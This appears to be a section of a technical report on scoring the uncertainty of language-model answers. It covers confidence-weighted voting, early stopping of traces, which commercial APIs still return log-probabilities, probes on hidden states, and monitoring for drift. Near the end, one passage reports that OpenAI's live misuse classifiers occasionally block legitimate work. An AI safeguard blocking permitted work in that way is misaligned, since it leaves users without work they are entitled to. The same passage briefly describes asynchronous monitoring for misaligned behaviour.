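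exp(cᵢ / T) / [exp(c₁ / T) + … + exp(c_m / T)]

where cᵢ is the confidence in that trace, m is the number of traces and T is a constant fitted for each model and type of confidence score. A large T makes the weights nearly equal, which is ordinary voting, and a very small T gives nearly all the weight to the most confident trace.

In an idealised case with one right and one wrong answer, a model that is right 60% of the time needs 40 samples before a majority vote is right 90% of the time. If right answers counted double, fewer than ten would be enough. The gain was smaller in tests on nine models with 2 to 123 billion parameters. With p(True) as the confidence score, five weighted traces were as accurate as 8.4 unweighted ones, and ten were as accurate as 18.6. By the compute formula, escalating a fifth of queries would take an average of 2.0 generations per query with five weighted traces,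 instead of 2.7 with ordinary voting.

The best-calibrated confidence score was the least useful for weighting. When the model rated each answer as 0 or 1, the calibration error was 0.005 after rescaling, but weighting reduced the number of samples by only 10% with ten traces. For p(True), the calibration error was 0.030 and the reduction was 46%. A score can be well calibrated because it separates easy questions from hard ones, yet give every answer to the same question the same confidence. Such a score helps in deciding which questions to escalate, but not in choosing between answers to the same question. Even p(True) gave the right answer the higher confidence in only 62.3% of pairs of answers to the same question, where chance is 50%.

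A service can also stop bad traces early. *Deep Think with Confidence* (2025) ends a trace when the model's confidence over a recent stretch falls below a threshold, and *Funnel of Thoughts* stops unpromising traces using only their text.

All these methods were designed to find the best answer, and some would distort a measure of disagreement. If a service discards the least confident traces, the remaining ones will probably agree more, so their semantic entropy will understate the model's uncertainty. A service that needs both a better answer and an uncertainty score should record the traces it discards, or use a stopping rule designed for estimating entropy, such as the Bayesian one described earlier.

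### What commercial models return

Many first-stage scores require token probabilities, which developers usually receive as log-probabilities (logprobs). Most leading commercial reasoning models no longer provide them.

OpenAI's guide tells developers to remove the logprobs and temperature settings from their requests unless they switch reasoning off. Developers can switch it off in GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but not in GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol, so those two models provide no token probabilities. The guide does not cover GPT-6.2.

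Support for token probabilities can also be inconsistent when reasoning is off. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, developers tested several versions from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4. They could usually get the probability of the chosen token, but requests for two or more alternatives caused server errors on some versions. G-NLL can be computed from the chosen tokens' probabilities alone, but entropy also requires those of the alternatives.

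Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* describes an interface that lets developers call Claude models with OpenAI's software. The interface ignores requests for logprobs and always returns that field empty. On Claude 4.7 and later, developers cannot set the temperature below 1, which rules out greedy decoding. They can still measure disagreement among samples, but the interface gives one answer per request, so ten samples require ten requests.

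Google added logprobs to Gemini on its Vertex AI platform in July 2025, and Dong (2025), in *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*, presented them as a way to build more reliable applications. Developers later reported, in *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, that requests for logprobs that had previously worked were returning errors. J_Kvt asked whether this was a bug in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*. The reply on Google's forum was that Gemini 3 models no longer return logprobs by design, with no mention of Gemini 4.

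xAI's *Chat Completions* lists logprobs as unsupported for Grok 4.20 and newer models. Unlike Anthropic's interface, xAI's can return several answers to one request, and xAI charges for the tokens in all of them.

It is less clear whether DeepSeek provides logprobs in its reasoning mode. DeepSeek's *Thinking Mode* does not include logprobs among the settings that this mode rejects, and Spring's *DeepSeek Chat*, the documentation for a third-party software library, lists both a logprobs option and a reasoning switch. Neither document confirms that the two work together. DeepSeek does return the full text of the reasoning trace, so customers can measure its length and count the hedges in it.

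Customers whose model doesn't return logprobs can still use stated confidence, response length, the wording of any visible reasoning trace, and repeated sampling. They could also ask a second, less expensive model with reasoning switched off whether the answer is true, and use its probability for "True" if the provider returns one. However, this second model might be much weaker than the one it checks.

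Anthropic's and xAI's interfaces both ignore requests for logprobs without returning an error. G-NLL is a sum over tokens, and the sum of an empty list is zero, which is also the score for complete certainty. A program that doesn't check for missing values could accept every answer after a switch to one of these companies' models.

### Probes, hidden states and fast attention

Neither Anthropic's nor xAI's list of response fields includes hidden states or attention weights. Probes and uncertainty heads are therefore practical only for the companies that run these models and anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own hardware.

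Even on a company's own servers, attention weights can be hard to get. Fast servers usually compute attention with FlashAttention or a similar routine, which processes the text in blocks and never stores the full table of weights. The uncertainty head designed by Shelmanov and colleagues needs some of those weights. Switching to a slower routine that stores them would lose much of the speed advantage of single-answer scores.

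Fortunately, that head needs only the weights on the two preceding tokens, and a server can recompute them. Each weight is

weight = exp(s) / Z

where s measures the match between the current token and the earlier one, and Z is the sum of exp(s) over all the tokens that the model can attend to. FlashAttention has to calculate Z anyway. Mistral 7B has 2,048 such weights per token, and each needs a product of two vectors of 128 numbers. That is about 260,000 multiplications, compared with roughly 7 billion to generate the token. The main obstacle is the engineering work of changing the server's software. Hidden states are easier, because every layer has to pass them to the next one.

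### When the model or the questions change

A probe depends on the internal representations of one model, so a company has to retrain the probe whenever it replaces or further trains that model. Xiong and colleagues likewise trained a separate decision network for each of their five models, although the network's inputs are probabilities and text features instead of hidden states. Labeling and training require modest resources, as described earlier, but the company has to finish both before the new model goes live or use a score that needs no training in the meantime.

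Untrained scores also need new thresholds when the model changes. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra did better than earlier models in several evaluations while writing substantially fewer tokens. A service that escalates long answers would probably escalate too few if it kept its old threshold after switching to such a model, because even the wrong answers would be shorter.

Customers may not always notice when a provider changes how a model runs. According to DeepSeek's documentation, requests for low reasoning effort from its V4 Pro model run at high effort, and the company announced that it would change this in August 2026. That could shorten the traces even if customers changed nothing in their own software. xAI returns a system fingerprint with each response, which customers can log to detect changes to xAI's servers, but Anthropic's compatibility interface leaves that field empty.

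New kinds of question can make a score unreliable even if the model stays the same. The share of queries escalated is the easiest warning sign because tracking it requires no extra computation. If it rises from 20% to 35%, the average query uses 4.5 generations instead of 3. A service can keep its compute use fixed by always escalating the most doubtful fifth of queries, but when questions get harder, more errors will fall outside that fifth.

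The share of escalated queries can also stay level while the score gets worse. To detect this, a service can run full sampling on a few randomly chosen queries, including ones the score accepted. Checking one query in a thousand with ten extra samples would add an average of only 0.01 generations per query.

Suppose the samples normally disagree strongly on 5% of accepted answers. If each check covers 1,000 accepted answers, the margin of error is about 1.4 percentage points, so a rise to 8% would be easy to detect. At the list prices used earlier, each check would cost about $80 for queries like the document example and $2,000 for those like the reasoning example, plus the cost of comparing the answers.

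This kind of monitoring shows whether the score still predicts disagreement, but not whether the model has started to repeat more of its errors across samples. To detect that, a service needs some answers marked right or wrong, either by people or against a reliable reference. It can use the same answers to reset the threshold and refit the conversion from score to probability.

### What companies have documented

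Some developers already use token probabilities as a confidence score in their products, but they can do so only while their provider makes logprobs available. In *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, another thread on OpenAI's forum, a developer had to give up logprobs when moving to GPT-5 mini and asked for other ways to score confidence. Such posts don't show how common the practice is or how well the scores worked.

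OpenAI's classifiers for detecting misuse, rather than uncertainty, are the clearest evidence that a very large service can check answers while it writes them. The GPT-5.6 section of OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* describes how these classifiers look for misuse in cybersecurity and biology as the model generates its output. Generation sometimes pauses for several seconds while the classifiers review the output, and they occasionally block legitimate work. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI also runs a separate check for misaligned behaviour asynchronously, so generation does not have to wait for the result.

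An uncertainty check could work in either way, depending on whether the service is meant to withhold doubtful answers or only add a warning. OpenAI's guide shows that live checks are feasible at this scale, but it does not state how much computation its classifiers take or whether they use hidden states, so it cannot be used to estimate the computation a probe would need.

The guide does not mention a score for factual errors, and neither Anthropic's nor xAI's list of response fields includes one. These pages cover only what customers receive, so the companies may use such scores internally. A customer who wants one has to build it, but open-source toolkits such as LM-Polygraph and uqlm provide ready-made versions of many of the scores.
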